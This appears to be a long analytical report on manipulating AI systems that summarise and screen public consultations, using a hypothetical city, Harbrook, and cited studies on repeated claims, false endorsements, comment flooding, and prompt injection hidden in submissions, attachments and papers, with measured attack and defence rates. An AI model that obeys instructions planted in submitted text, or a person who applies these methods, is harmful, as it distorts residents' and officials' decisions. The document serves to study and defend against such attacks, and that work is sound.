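The closest measurements of how wording affects a model come from web search, where site owners already compete for a place in its answers. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) compared 15 features of web pages and found that evidence-like content gave the strongest boost in ChatGPT's answers. A real count of people using the Mill Lane steps gives the city a reason to act, but a resident who invents the count gets the same boost because the model can't verify it.

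A document's position in the model's input may matter more than its wording. In *C-SEO Bench* (2025), placing a document first improved its rank in the answer far more than any rewriting method did. But the effect depends on the task and the model. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found almost no effect of position when models summarised several news articles. In the European Parliament study, the favoured position varied by model. Timing a comment to get a good position therefore helps only someone who knows which model is being used, and Harbrook can remove the advantage by shuffling written comments.

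Padding a submission can give it more influence over a summary, because a summariser condenses whatever it receives and a 3,000-word submission supplies as much text as fifty 60-word comments. This differs from comparing two texts, where Norman and colleagues found that recent models hardly favour longer answers. Length is ordinary persuasion when the extra words contain extra reasons. The stepwise method removes most of the advantage of padding.

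Evron and Schneier expect AI notetakers to gain defences, such as discounting cue phrases and giving repeated content less weight. They also suggest favouring points that many speakers agree on over points made forcefully. That would limit one insistent speaker's influence, but it would also count against a resident who was the only one to ask for a ramp.

### One claim in several versions

Repeating a claim makes a model more likely to accept it if the model doesn't keep track of where the claim came from. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked four models whether claims about invented people were true. The table shows how often each model accepted 80 false claims after reading news reports attributed to invented outlets.

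| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies of a claim as confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64 to 76%, which could be chance, but it accepted every claim that came in three wordings. More copies don't always help, since phi4's acceptance rate fell to 50% with ten copies. These models are no longer the strongest available, but a city that wants to run a model on its own computers might well choose a small one.

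Paraphrases of one document can change a model's answer more often than separate documents do. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer to a disputed question. Separate documents reversed 63 to 68% of the answers and paraphrases of a single document reversed 70 to 77%, although reversals by paraphrase took slightly more documents on average. Asking a model which document swayed it is little help, since Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified the most influential one on 26% of questions.

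People also find repeated statements more believable, but a clerk who recognises the same letter three times can count it once. Getting a model to do this is harder. When Metales and colleagues added a note that all the reports came from one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim but also every true one, so it was treating the note as a warning instead of counting the reports as one source. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) likewise reports that an instruction about copies can make a model give less weight to evidence that isn't a copy. In medicine, *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models may give a clinical trial too much weight even when they can recognise that two papers describe the same trial.

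The alternative is to remove copies before the model reads anything. Software that compares overlapping runs of words linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but it missed all 600 rewrites by three language models. Metales and colleagues therefore tried a second test, which flags a report if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers and quotations are new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 added invented details, the test caught 74%. Short comments on a consultation would be harder to separate, since two strangers who write about the steps at Mill Lane will mention the same few things.

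### Borrowed authority and the AI delegate

A claimed endorsement exploits the weight models give to source labels. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people and places. Most preferred claims attributed to a government body or newspaper over those attributed to an individual or social media user, but repeating the less trusted source's claim could reverse the preference. Writers can easily add such labels, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes the weight of evidence even when nothing in the text authenticates it.

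Citing a real endorsement is ordinary persuasion, but a model that can't verify the endorsement may treat it as suspect. When Metales and colleagues put the names Reuters, AP and BBC News on three identical reports, phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55%.

*I Built Myself an AI Delegate* tests invented endorsements on two voting advisers. The author, a political scientist, built the first on Claude Opus 4.5 as a personal delegate and gave it instructions describing their own views on corporate governance. It recommended voting against a shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems, and the author agreed with its reasons. The author then added false claims that large investors and both main proxy advisers backed the proposal, followed by an instruction to vote for it. The model could read this text, but people couldn't see it. The delegate changed its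 recommendation to yes.

The author blames the false endorsements, but the message also contained a direct command, so this one test can't show which part changed the vote.

The second adviser followed the principles of the proxy adviser ISS and ran on the older Claude Sonnet 4. It agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 real shareholder proposals and resisted most attempts at reframing, unlike a version without those principles. But one visible addition changed its recommendation. The adviser had opposed a proposal for a report on Disney's diversity programmes as a matter for management, but supported it after the author added a section called an "evaluation framework". The section described the subject as a priority for institutional investors and claimed that major asset managers supported the ideas.

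This second case involved no hidden text and no change to the proposal's substance. The account doesn't include the number of failed reframings, so the attack success rate, the share of attempted manipulations that change the output as the attacker intended, is unknown. It does show that reframing can change the model's output and that detailed voting principles offer some protection. The author recommends instructing the model to focus on what a proposal requires rather than on claims about who supports it.

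### Flooding a consultation

A submitter who can produce thousands of different letters doesn't need to make any one of them persuasive. Officials and models both use the volume of letters to measure support, and flooding exploits this. It is ordinary politics for 20,000 people to sign a letter about a view they hold, but it is deceptive to send letters on behalf of people who never agreed to them.

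That may have happened in Southern California in June 2025, when the regional air quality agency's board rejected fees on gas heaters and furnaces by 7 votes to 5. According to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report republished by GovTech, a campaign had sent more than 20,000 comments opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing letters. The agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, three knew nothing about the comments.

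Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were false, and it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. Insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge the rules, and nearly 40 local governments opposed them. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that environmental and health groups have called for an investigation.

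*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in submissions to AI. The cases include consultations on environmental assessments in Germany, local plans in the UK and energy policy in Japan. Submissions became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. The study can't establish how much AI contributed, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released. German and Japanese authorities responded by dismissing consultation responses in batches, which could also discard genuine comments that resembled the rest.

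Other evidence suggests that flooding is far from universal. For *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the Technology Policy Institute ran a detector on two proceedings of the US communications regulator and found very few machine-written comments, though one proceeding had only 61 comments. Spangher and colleagues conclude from their collection of comments that low-quality input does not swamp US rulemaking, contrary to what many people believe.

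Comment counts can mislead even when no AI is involved. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a form that asked how many people a comment represented and accepted any number up to 999,999. When they tested it, one count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. News reports had said that another proposal received 500,000 comments, but the true figure was about 164,000. The government removed that question from the form in September 2026.

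A city can still consider how many letters it receives if it keeps that count separate from the evidence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes counting form letters to show how much the public cares, without treating each one as independent technical evidence. Harbrook could list the request for lamps once and record that 500 people sent the same letter. The city would need to recognise copies and check that the senders exist.

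### One source in a merged text

A reader who distrusts a false comment in a list of ten can skip it and still read the other nine. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, point out that a merged summary removes this protection, because one source can change how all the others are presented. Suppose a rival falsely comments that a ramp would cost more than the city's limit of €300,000. If the summary reads "Residents want better access, but a ramp would exceed the cost limit", the false claim appears as a fact and as a reason to dismiss someone else's request. The reader can't tell which comment it came from.

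Jiang and colleagues propose scoring the sources and dropping the weak ones before writing the summary. Their system randomly divides the sources into two groups, drafts a summary of each group and splits the drafts into individual claims. It judges each source on claims from the other group, so that people can't write the claims used to judge their own source. A model then records whether the source supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

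To score a source against a peer, the system takes the share of claims on which both express the same stance. It then subtracts the share of comparisons in which the source's stance on one claim matches the peer's stance on a different claim. This removes agreement that comes from saying yes or no to everything. The source's final score is its average over all peers.

Suppose the four claims are that (1) the steps are the only way down, (2) the path is dark at night, (3) the bank floods every winter and (4) a ramp would cost over €300,000. Only claims 1 and 2 are true. Ben answers all four correctly, and the system scores three other residents against him. For the second part of the score, it compares their answers on claims 1, 2, 3 and 4 with Ben's on claims 2, 3, 4 and 1, respectively.

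| Resident | Answers | Same-claim matches | Different-claim matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes, yes, no, no | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Carla | no, no, no, no | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Dev | no, no, yes, yes | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | −0.5 |

Jiang and colleagues prove that the expected score against a peer is 2π(1−π) × α₁α₂ × η₁η₂, if the peer is equally reliable on every claim. π is the share of claims that are true, α is how often each source takes a stance, and η is the chance that a source supports a true claim minus the chance that it supports a false one. For Ana and Ben, α and η are 1 and π is one half, so the expected score is 0.5. Carla's answers don't depend on the truth, so her η is zero and so is her expected score. If the peers are informative on average, a source maximises its expected score by reporting honestly.

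In the main tests, each question came with five accurate documents (one of them very short), one deceptive document and one containing injected instructions. The system kept sources that scored at least 0.06. The share of correct answers rose from 25.1% with an ordinary summary to 72.3% with the system on one set of questions, and from 15.6% to 77.1% on another. On 43 questions with mostly real web pages, it rose from 46.3% to 65.9%. The scores separated truthful sources from deceptive ones less clearly there, with the deceptive source averaging 0.047 and one of the truthful ones 0.049.

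The short accurate document averaged 0.039 and 0.053 in the two main tests, below the threshold. Brevity is risky under the formula because a comment that takes a stance on one in ten of other people's claims has an expected score of at most 0.05, even if it and all its peers are perfectly accurate. A resident who writes only about the ramp, while everyone else writes about lamps, could therefore lose her place in the summary without contradicting anyone.

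### Colluders and lone dissenters

Jiang and colleagues tested peer-agreement scoring against four sources that, like Carla, contradicted every claim. A simple majority rule gave these four the highest scores, and 9.5% of its summaries were correct. Peer-agreement scoring gave them scores near zero, and 74.2% of its summaries were correct. But the truthful sources also scored low, at about 0.03, and the test used a threshold of 0.01. The usual threshold of 0.06 would probably have removed most of the truthful sources, so an operator has to know roughly how many sources are unreliable before choosing a threshold.

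Colluders who agree on specific lies are more dangerous. Suppose Ana and Ben face four submissions with Dev's answers. Each of the four gains 0.5 from each of its three allies and loses 0.5 to each of the two honest residents, for an average of 0.1. Ana and Ben each average −0.3. At a threshold of 0.06, the system would keep all four false submissions and drop both honest ones. The proof excludes this case by assuming that peers are informative on average and don't copy one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates first, but text matching would miss copies reworded by a language model.

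The score also can't distinguish a lone liar from a lone truthful witness. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if ten sources agree and one contradicts them, agreement alone gives no reason to favour the lone source. They suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation. In Harbrook, that could help an engineer who knows who owns the river bank, but a resident commenting for the first time has no reputation.

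This method is poorly suited to opinions. The two residents who don't want lamps shining into their bedrooms disagree with the five who want lamps, but none of the seven is wrong. Harbrook could use peer agreement to flag doubtful claims about costs, flooding or ownership for a clerk to check, and keep every request on the list regardless of its author's score.

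## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in submissions

A rival's lie about the ramp's cost works only if the model treats it as true. A submitter can also try prompt injection, which means putting instructions to the model in a proposal. Suppose Harbrook's software puts several proposals into one prompt, and the proposal for a car park includes a line telling the model to mark the ramp as ineligible. If the model follows that instruction, it excludes the ramp even though nobody has argued against it.

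### Why restricting access doesn't help

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis by Jairo Gudiño-Rosero, sorts attacks on these systems by the access they require. Tampering with a model's training data or settings requires access to computers belonging to the city or its supplier, and passwords and staff checks can keep most people out. Prompt injection requires only permission to submit text, which consultations are meant to give people.

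Harbrook could ask for proof of residence, allow one proposal per person and limit the length of each proposal. These rules would limit flooding and help the city identify an attacker afterwards, but the attacker may well be a resident with a genuine account. Replacing free text with tick boxes would prevent injection, but residents could no longer propose anything that wasn't on the list, such as a ramp.

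Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on websites, but is harder to prevent. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and badly written software runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their own commands and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix doesn't work for language models. A model has no separate place for instructions, so markers and training make it less likely to obey instructions in a submission but can't guarantee that it won't.

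David C therefore doubts that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection, and advises organisations to limit what a deceived model can do. An attacker gains less from a model that can only recommend a rejection to a clerk than from one that can reject proposals itself. David C also warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword the same instruction endlessly.

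People have begun to hide instructions in official filings. LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026) reports that in 2026 a Connecticut court sanctioned a man representing himself who had put instructions in white, three-point type in a filing, telling any AI system that processed it to side with him. According to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026), the judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file electronically, which may be the first sanction of its kind in the United States. Techdirt reports that after he was caught, he hid more instructions.

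The case shows that a member of the public with no special access will try an injection, but it isn't evidence that the method works. A year earlier, in a post that Techdirt quotes, the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel warned that invisible instructions could bias a summary, a compliance check or a system that sorts cases by priority, and Harbrook's model does all three jobs.

### The main kinds of attack

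An attacker can hide the instructions or leave them in plain view. Hidden instructions may be white text on a white page, or sit in the file's metadata alongside details such as the author and date. A clerk who opens the file sees nothing unusual, but software that extracts the text passes the hidden instructions to the model with everything else. A clerk who read the submission would notice visible instructions, but a city that uses a model to handle 640 submissions may not have a clerk read each one.

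Some attacks are ordinary sentences, while others are strings of characters that look like nonsense to people but push the model towards a particular output. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that attackers find such strings by automated search, using the model's internal numbers. This is a risk for a city that runs a freely downloadable model to keep residents' data on its own computers, because an attacker can download the same model and use it to search for these strings.

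Attackers also differ in how they try to replace the city's task. Some tell the model to ignore its instructions and do something else. Others write a fake finished answer, so that the model treats the original task as complete and the text that follows as its next request. With either method, they can promote one view, erase another or change the subject. They may give a plain command or support it with an emotional appeal, invented experts or statistics, or a claim that the group can never agree.

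### One planted text among a few opinions

A chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tests how well such attacks change consensus statements. It uses opinions that people in the UK wrote in 2023 for the Habermas Machine study. Each prompt contains a question, such as whether companies should have to pay a living wage, and answers from three to six participants. The researchers kept 301 questions that began with "Should" and tested attacks on 62 of them.

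For each prompt, a model first wrote a consensus statement from the genuine opinions. The researchers then replaced one opinion with an attack in readable English and had the model write another statement. They used 20 attack texts, four for each style of persuasion, and varied whether the attack supported or criticised the policy and whether it imitated a finished answer. A small classifier labelled every statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. In a separate test, the classifier's labels for opinions matched those of the larger model GPT-4o 98% of the time.

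They repeated this with seven small models, including Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. An earlier version of the work, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025), covered three models and scored the results differently, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the thesis.

The researchers kept only the cases where the first statement matched the group's majority view, which left 35,521 pairs of statements. The table shows how often one planted text moved the statement to the side the attacker wanted.

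| First statement | Supportive attack moved it to agreement | Critical attack moved it to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| On the opposite side | 58% | 35.3% |

Ambiguous statements were the easiest to move with all seven models. A group of five residents discussing the ramp shows why. Suppose two want it, two oppose it and one is unsure, and an attack in favour replaces the unsure resident's comment. The other four comments balance out, so nothing outweighs the planted text. If four residents had opposed the ramp, at least three opposing comments would have remained.

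Part of the effect comes simply from changing the balance of opinions. A genuine supporter in place of the unsure resident would also have produced a majority for the ramp, so a shift from ambiguity to agreement doesn't prove that the model obeyed an order. Separating the two explanations would require replacing the same text with an ordinary opinion. But the wording of the planted text also mattered, because all five styles of attack replaced exactly one opinion and they weren't equally effective. Commands and claims that agreement was impossible changed the most statements, while emotional appeals, invented experts and false statistics changed fewer.

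The researchers conclude that the models are vulnerable mainly because they confuse participants' text with instructions, and less because they are open to persuasion. This may help explain why the political scientist's voting delegate changed its recommendation in the test, after receiving both false endorsements and a command. The command may have had more effect than the endorsements, although the delegate ran on a much stronger model than any of these seven.

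Closely divided groups are also the ones whose summaries matter most. If almost everyone supports the ramp, an official will probably hear about it some other way. If residents are split, the official may rely on the statement to learn which way they lean, and one person can change which side the statement favors.

The researchers used the 2024 manifestos of 15 UK parties to work out which parties would benefit from each shift. In nearly all the models, attacks that favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, succeeded more often than those favouring left-wing pro-independence parties, such as the Scottish National Party and Sinn Féin. The attacks used the same templates with different policies, so differences in the attackers' skill can't explain the gap. But the manifestos take positions on different questions, so the gap could come from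 the mix of questions as well as from the models' own leanings. Either way, a city can't assume that attacks from opposing sides will cancel out.

### What each layer of defence added

The researchers then built a defence in three layers and tested it on LLaMA 3.1 8B. The failure rate in the table is the share of statements whose direction was wrong after an attack. It includes changes that the attacker didn't intend, so it is broader than the attack success rate.

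| Defence | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training to count | 20.2% |

The detector is a separate language model that reads each text individually and decides whether it contains an injection. If it does, the software replaces the text with a note that an opinion was deleted. The detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions.

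The detector cut the failure rate by only about ten percentage points. If the attacks had caused all the failures, the rate should have fallen to about 0.4%, so most of the remaining failures had another cause. The most likely cause is that the model is bad at counting opinions. Even without an attack, LLaMA's statement missed the majority view 63.1% of the time, and two other small models missed it 56% and 60% of the time. The experiment included only cases in which the first statement was right, but after a deletion the model has to work out the majority again from a different prompt, and it may get it wrong this time.

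Deleting a text can also change the right answer. Suppose three residents support the ramp, two oppose it, and the attack replaces a supporter's comment. Once the detector deletes the attack, the remaining comments are tied two to two, and the correct statement is ambiguous. A model that reports support for the ramp fails under this rule, even though it would have been right about the original five residents.

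The majority rule is also a debatable standard for a consensus statement. By this measure, the Habermas Machine's own statements missed the majority view 56.2% of the time, although participants liked them. A statement meant to express common ground may be designed not to take the majority's side. The failure rates therefore matter most to a city that wants a summary to show which side has more support.

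In the second layer, structured opinions, the classifier labels each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous, and another model lists the reasons given. The model that writes the statement sees only these labels and lists, not the residents' own words. A command is less likely to get through this step, but so is the wheelchair user's anger about her six years of waiting. The model that lists the reasons can also invent one or pass on part of an attack.

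The third layer is extra training. LLaMA wrote six answers to each training prompt and received a higher reward for those that used the required format, resembled the statement written without an attack and matched the majority. Over 4,500 rounds, it learned to list each person's position and count the positions before writing the statement. This cut the failure rate by 21.4 percentage points, more than the other two layers combined.

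Replacing the extra training with a simpler aid, a calculator that the model could use to count positions, worked nearly as well, with a failure rate of 29.6%. Training methods designed to resist injection did worse, with failure rates of 46 to 47%. This suggests that Harbrook should have ordinary software count the residents' positions before it spends money on a specialised model.

Even with all three layers in place, some attacks turned between 27 and 29% of the statements that had opposed a policy into ambiguous ones. An attacker who can't get the city to report support for the car park may still be able to hide a clear majority against it.

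The full defence also changed the direction of about 15% of statements when there was no attack. If Harbrook produced 100 statements and attackers targeted two of them, then at the rates in the experiment, the defence would prevent fewer than one failure and change about 15 of the other 98 statements. The 15% figure doesn't show how many of the changed statements were worse, because it only compares the defended model's direction with the undefended model's. A city that expects few attacks should find that out before it installs the full defence.

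The detector's perfect record on genuine opinions may not hold for city consultations either. Its instructions prohibit any mention of AI or of technical processes in the system. None of the opinions in the test broke this rule badly enough for the detector to delete them, but they came from a research study on topics such as the minimum wage. A Harbrook resident who objects to the city's use of AI to read comments would break the rule without trying to manipulate anything. The researchers also tried a simpler filter that flags any text with more than one grammatical command. Residents often write comments like "Fix the steps and light the path", which this filter would flag because it contains two commands.

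The attacks in the final test also closely resembled those the model had trained on, because the researchers used four of the eight versions of each style for training and the other four for testing. They did not test attacks made of nonsense characters. They expect attackers to study any published detector and learn to evade it. They also judged each statement only by its direction, so they could miss an attack that made a statement leave out the ramp but still correctly report that most residents want a better river path.

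### The municipal casework assistant

Harbrook's eligibility check is more like the test system for municipal aid applications that Cisneros-González and colleagues built. The assistant in that system reads an application and its attachments, summarises them, extracts key facts, sends the file to the right office and checks it against the rules. A caseworker would then decide. The test used the real rules of three schemes from a partner municipality: a housing allowance for young people, a grant for small businesses to buy digital technology, and emergency social aid.

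The researchers started from applications that didn't meet the rules and added attacks with six aims, such as getting the assistant to propose approval or to insert false payment details. They wrote each attack in five variants and put it in five places, including the visible text, attachments and hidden text. They tried every combination on four inexpensive models from 2026, with no defence and with each of four kinds of defence, for a total of 3,000 trials. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small. Another 1,000 trials used honest applications to measure how much each defence harmed ordinary applicants.

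| Defence | Attack success rate | Honest files with every checked field correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 80.5% |
| Markers inserted throughout the applicant's text | 11.5% | 59.0% |
| Applicant's text set apart, with rules about what to obey | 10.8% | 78.0% |
| Filter that looks for commands | 5.3% | 80.5% |
| All three combined | 2.3% | 59.0% |

An honest file counted as correct only if the assistant got the proposed decision, every eligibility criterion and every entry in the document checklist right. Nearly one file in five failed this test even without an attack or a defence. The markers caused more failures because they break up the sentences the model has to read. They account for the fall to 59.0%, since the filter did not reduce accuracy and the other method reduced it only slightly.

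The combined defence stops the most attacks, but it also leads to errors in more honest files than the filter alone. Suppose Harbrook receives 1,000 applications, ten of which contain attacks like these. With the filter alone, about 0.5 attacks succeed and 193 of the 990 honest files contain an error. With the combined defence, about 0.2 attacks succeed and 406 honest files contain an error. That is roughly 700 more files with errors for each additional attack prevented, so the filter alone is the better choice unless attacks are far more common or far more harmful than ordinary mistakes.

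Across all attack trials, the success rate also varied widely by model, from 1.9% for the most resistant of the four to 15.1% for the least resistant. Visible text worked better than hidden text. Attacks succeeded in 12.5% of trials when placed in the application's free text and 11.5% when placed in the body of an attachment, compared with 4.7% for hidden text and metadata. A city that only removes white text from its files therefore remains exposed to the more effective attacks.

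### Why false facts get past a filter for commands

The overall success rate conceals large differences between the attackers' aims. Each percentage in the next table comes from 100 trials.

| Attacker's aim | No defence | Filter alone | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file to the wrong office | 38% | 2% | 2% |
| Insert false payment or contact details | 26% | 6% | 0% |
| Reveal the city's internal rules | 17% | 5% | 0% |
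| Falsify the summary | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Mark unmet requirements as met | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Get a proposal of approval | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The filter stopped almost every attempt to send a file to the wrong office, because these attacks relied on commands, which are out of place in an application for housing aid. It made no difference to attacks that falsified summaries. The researchers read the successful ones and found that most contained no command. The attacker had put a plausible false number in an attachment, such as an income low enough to qualify, while the official form showed the true income. The assistant then reported the false number as if the applicant had declared it. When an attack told the assistant to change the record, it usually failed or the assistant mentioned the discrepancy in its summary.

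At Harbrook, the engineers might record the car park's cost as €340,000, over the €300,000 limit, while the proposer's attached plan puts it at €280,000. Proposals should state their costs, so a filter that removed such sentences would also ruin honest proposals. Marking the plan as untrusted doesn't solve the problem either, because the model has to read untrusted text to identify what residents want. The model needs a rule for which source to rely on when two disagree, and none of the defences provides one.

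Cisneros-González and colleagues call this a provenance gap (provenance is where a piece of information came from) and present it only as a hypothesis. The evidence is thin, since only 8 of 100 attempts to falsify a summary succeeded without a defence. The model that scored the results also tended to count too many successes in this category, and a few of the supposedly false summaries were faithful to the record. With so few cases, the small differences between defences could be due to chance.

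The explanation is still plausible, and it points to a different remedy. The researchers suggest checking the output against the official record. Software could compare every number in Harbrook's summary with the engineers' figures and stop any summary that reports €280,000 for the car park. This check works only where the city holds an official value. The record can't be used to check a false statement that wheelchair users have stopped asking for the ramp, so a clerk would have to trace the statement to the comment it came from.

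The attacks that succeed most often aren't necessarily the most harmful. The researchers had the scoring model rate, from 0 to 4, the harm of a caseworker acting on the altered output. Sending a file to the wrong office succeeded most often but scored only 1 on average, because someone can usually send it back. False payment details and leaked rules both scored 4. The harm ranking would be different in a vote on proposals. A misfiled ramp proposal could miss the ballot deadline, and a leaked list of scoring criteria would help submitters tailor their proposals to the model.

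The test system had no real applicants or caseworkers, so it can't show how many errors an official would catch. The researchers also gave the models plain text instead of PDF or Word files, so they didn't test attacks on the software that reads those files. Their filter was simple, and a better detector might stop more commands, but it wouldn't stop a false number unless it also compared sources.

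### Stronger models and attackers who adapt

Both experiments used attacks that the researchers had written in advance. A real attacker can see the result, change the text and try again. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* describes a common way to automate this, in which a second language model writes an attack, reads the target's reply and revises the attack. This method only requires sending text to the target and reading its replies, without access to its internals.

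Defences that look strong against fixed attacks often fail against attacks that adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two such defences, one that marks which text the model should trust and one that repeats the original task after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The markers in the municipal experiment are a similar defence, so the 2.3% attack success rate measured there describes an attacker who submits a prepared text once. A persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

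The gap isn't always that wide. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On a small Qwen model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive ones 41.8%. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

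If Harbrook shows residents the eligibility verdict as soon as they submit, an attacker can test a new version every few minutes, while a verdict that comes weeks later may leave time for only one attempt per round. Even then, an attacker who knows which model the city uses and can guess its instructions can practise on a copy. Publishing the instructions helps residents check that the process is fair, but it also makes the attacker's copy more accurate.

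Newer models resist injection much better than the small ones in the two civic experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 0.21% of attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against the model, down from 3.77% for its predecessor. If 20 of Harbrook's 640 submissions in each round contained such attacks, about three would succeed every four rounds with the predecessor, and about one every 24 rounds with GPT-6 Astra.

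These figures come from tasks in which a model acts for a user, such as browsing websites, not from summaries of public opinion. OpenAI also trained the model against automated attackers and tested it with the same family of attackers, so an unfamiliar kind of attack might succeed more often. A model that ignores every hidden instruction can also still repeat a false number in a submission.

A model's resistance to prompt injection in one setting doesn't reliably carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of ten attempts would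 succeed 86% of the time. Some targets were therefore much harder to break than others, and the average success rate doesn't show which ones.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that strong models fail against persistent attacks. An automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to make models reveal secrets. Over more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings, all revealed every secret. The only defence that worked throughout was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it, which leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

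That software was searching for known secrets. Harbrook's would have a harder task, because nobody has a correct summary to compare the model's with. A successful attack may also leave no visible trace, because people usually see only a model's final response (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026), and an altered ranking looks like any other.

Harbrook could measure its own risk by giving a few testers a copy of the system, last year's 640 ideas and a week to try to make the ramp request disappear. The testers should be free to revise their attacks and to use false facts as well as commands. Ordinary software can easily detect some of the damage they could do by checking that each of the 640 submissions still has an entry in the list of requests and that each rejection cites a rule. No text inside a submission can stop it from running these checks.

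## Peer review as a test of screening under attack

Academic peer review provides evidence about people who tried to manipulate real assessments for their own benefit, whereas Harbrook's testers would attack a copy of its system on request. In peer review, researchers submit papers to a journal or conference, other specialists assess them, and editors or a committee decide which to publish. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted only 6,552 of the 24,661 papers it received in 2026, or 26.6%.

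At ICML, reviewers score each paper, an area chair weighs the reviews and makes a recommendation, and program chairs make the final decision. Some organisers openly use language models in such processes. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The conference added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. Elsewhere, reviewers paste papers into a chatbot on their own, often against the rules. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) were AI-assisted.

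ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so researchers can have a model review the same papers and compare its scores with the human reviewers' scores, with and without an attack.

### Differences from a public vote

Peer reviewers are supposed to judge whether papers are sound, new and important, and the public never votes on those papers. A shortlist for a city budget should also represent what residents want. Peer review is therefore a better guide to Harbrook's ranking of 260 proposals for its engineers than to the ballot that follows.

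The opportunities for attack also differ. Several people review each paper and only some of them use a model, so a hidden instruction may reach one reviewer's chatbot and miss the rest. The author also has to guess which chatbot the reviewer uses. In Harbrook, one model scores every proposal, and an attacker may be able to find out which one. An author can plant text only in their own paper, whereas a submitter whose proposal shares a prompt with others can try to lower a rival's score. But attempts may be more common in peer review than in a city consultation, because machine learning researchers know more about language models than most residents do and an accepted paper can advance a career.

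### The papers with white text

In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions to AI tools. Most of the papers were in computer science and had not yet undergone formal peer review, according to the Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025). In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), Lin analysed 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a detailed outline for the model to follow.

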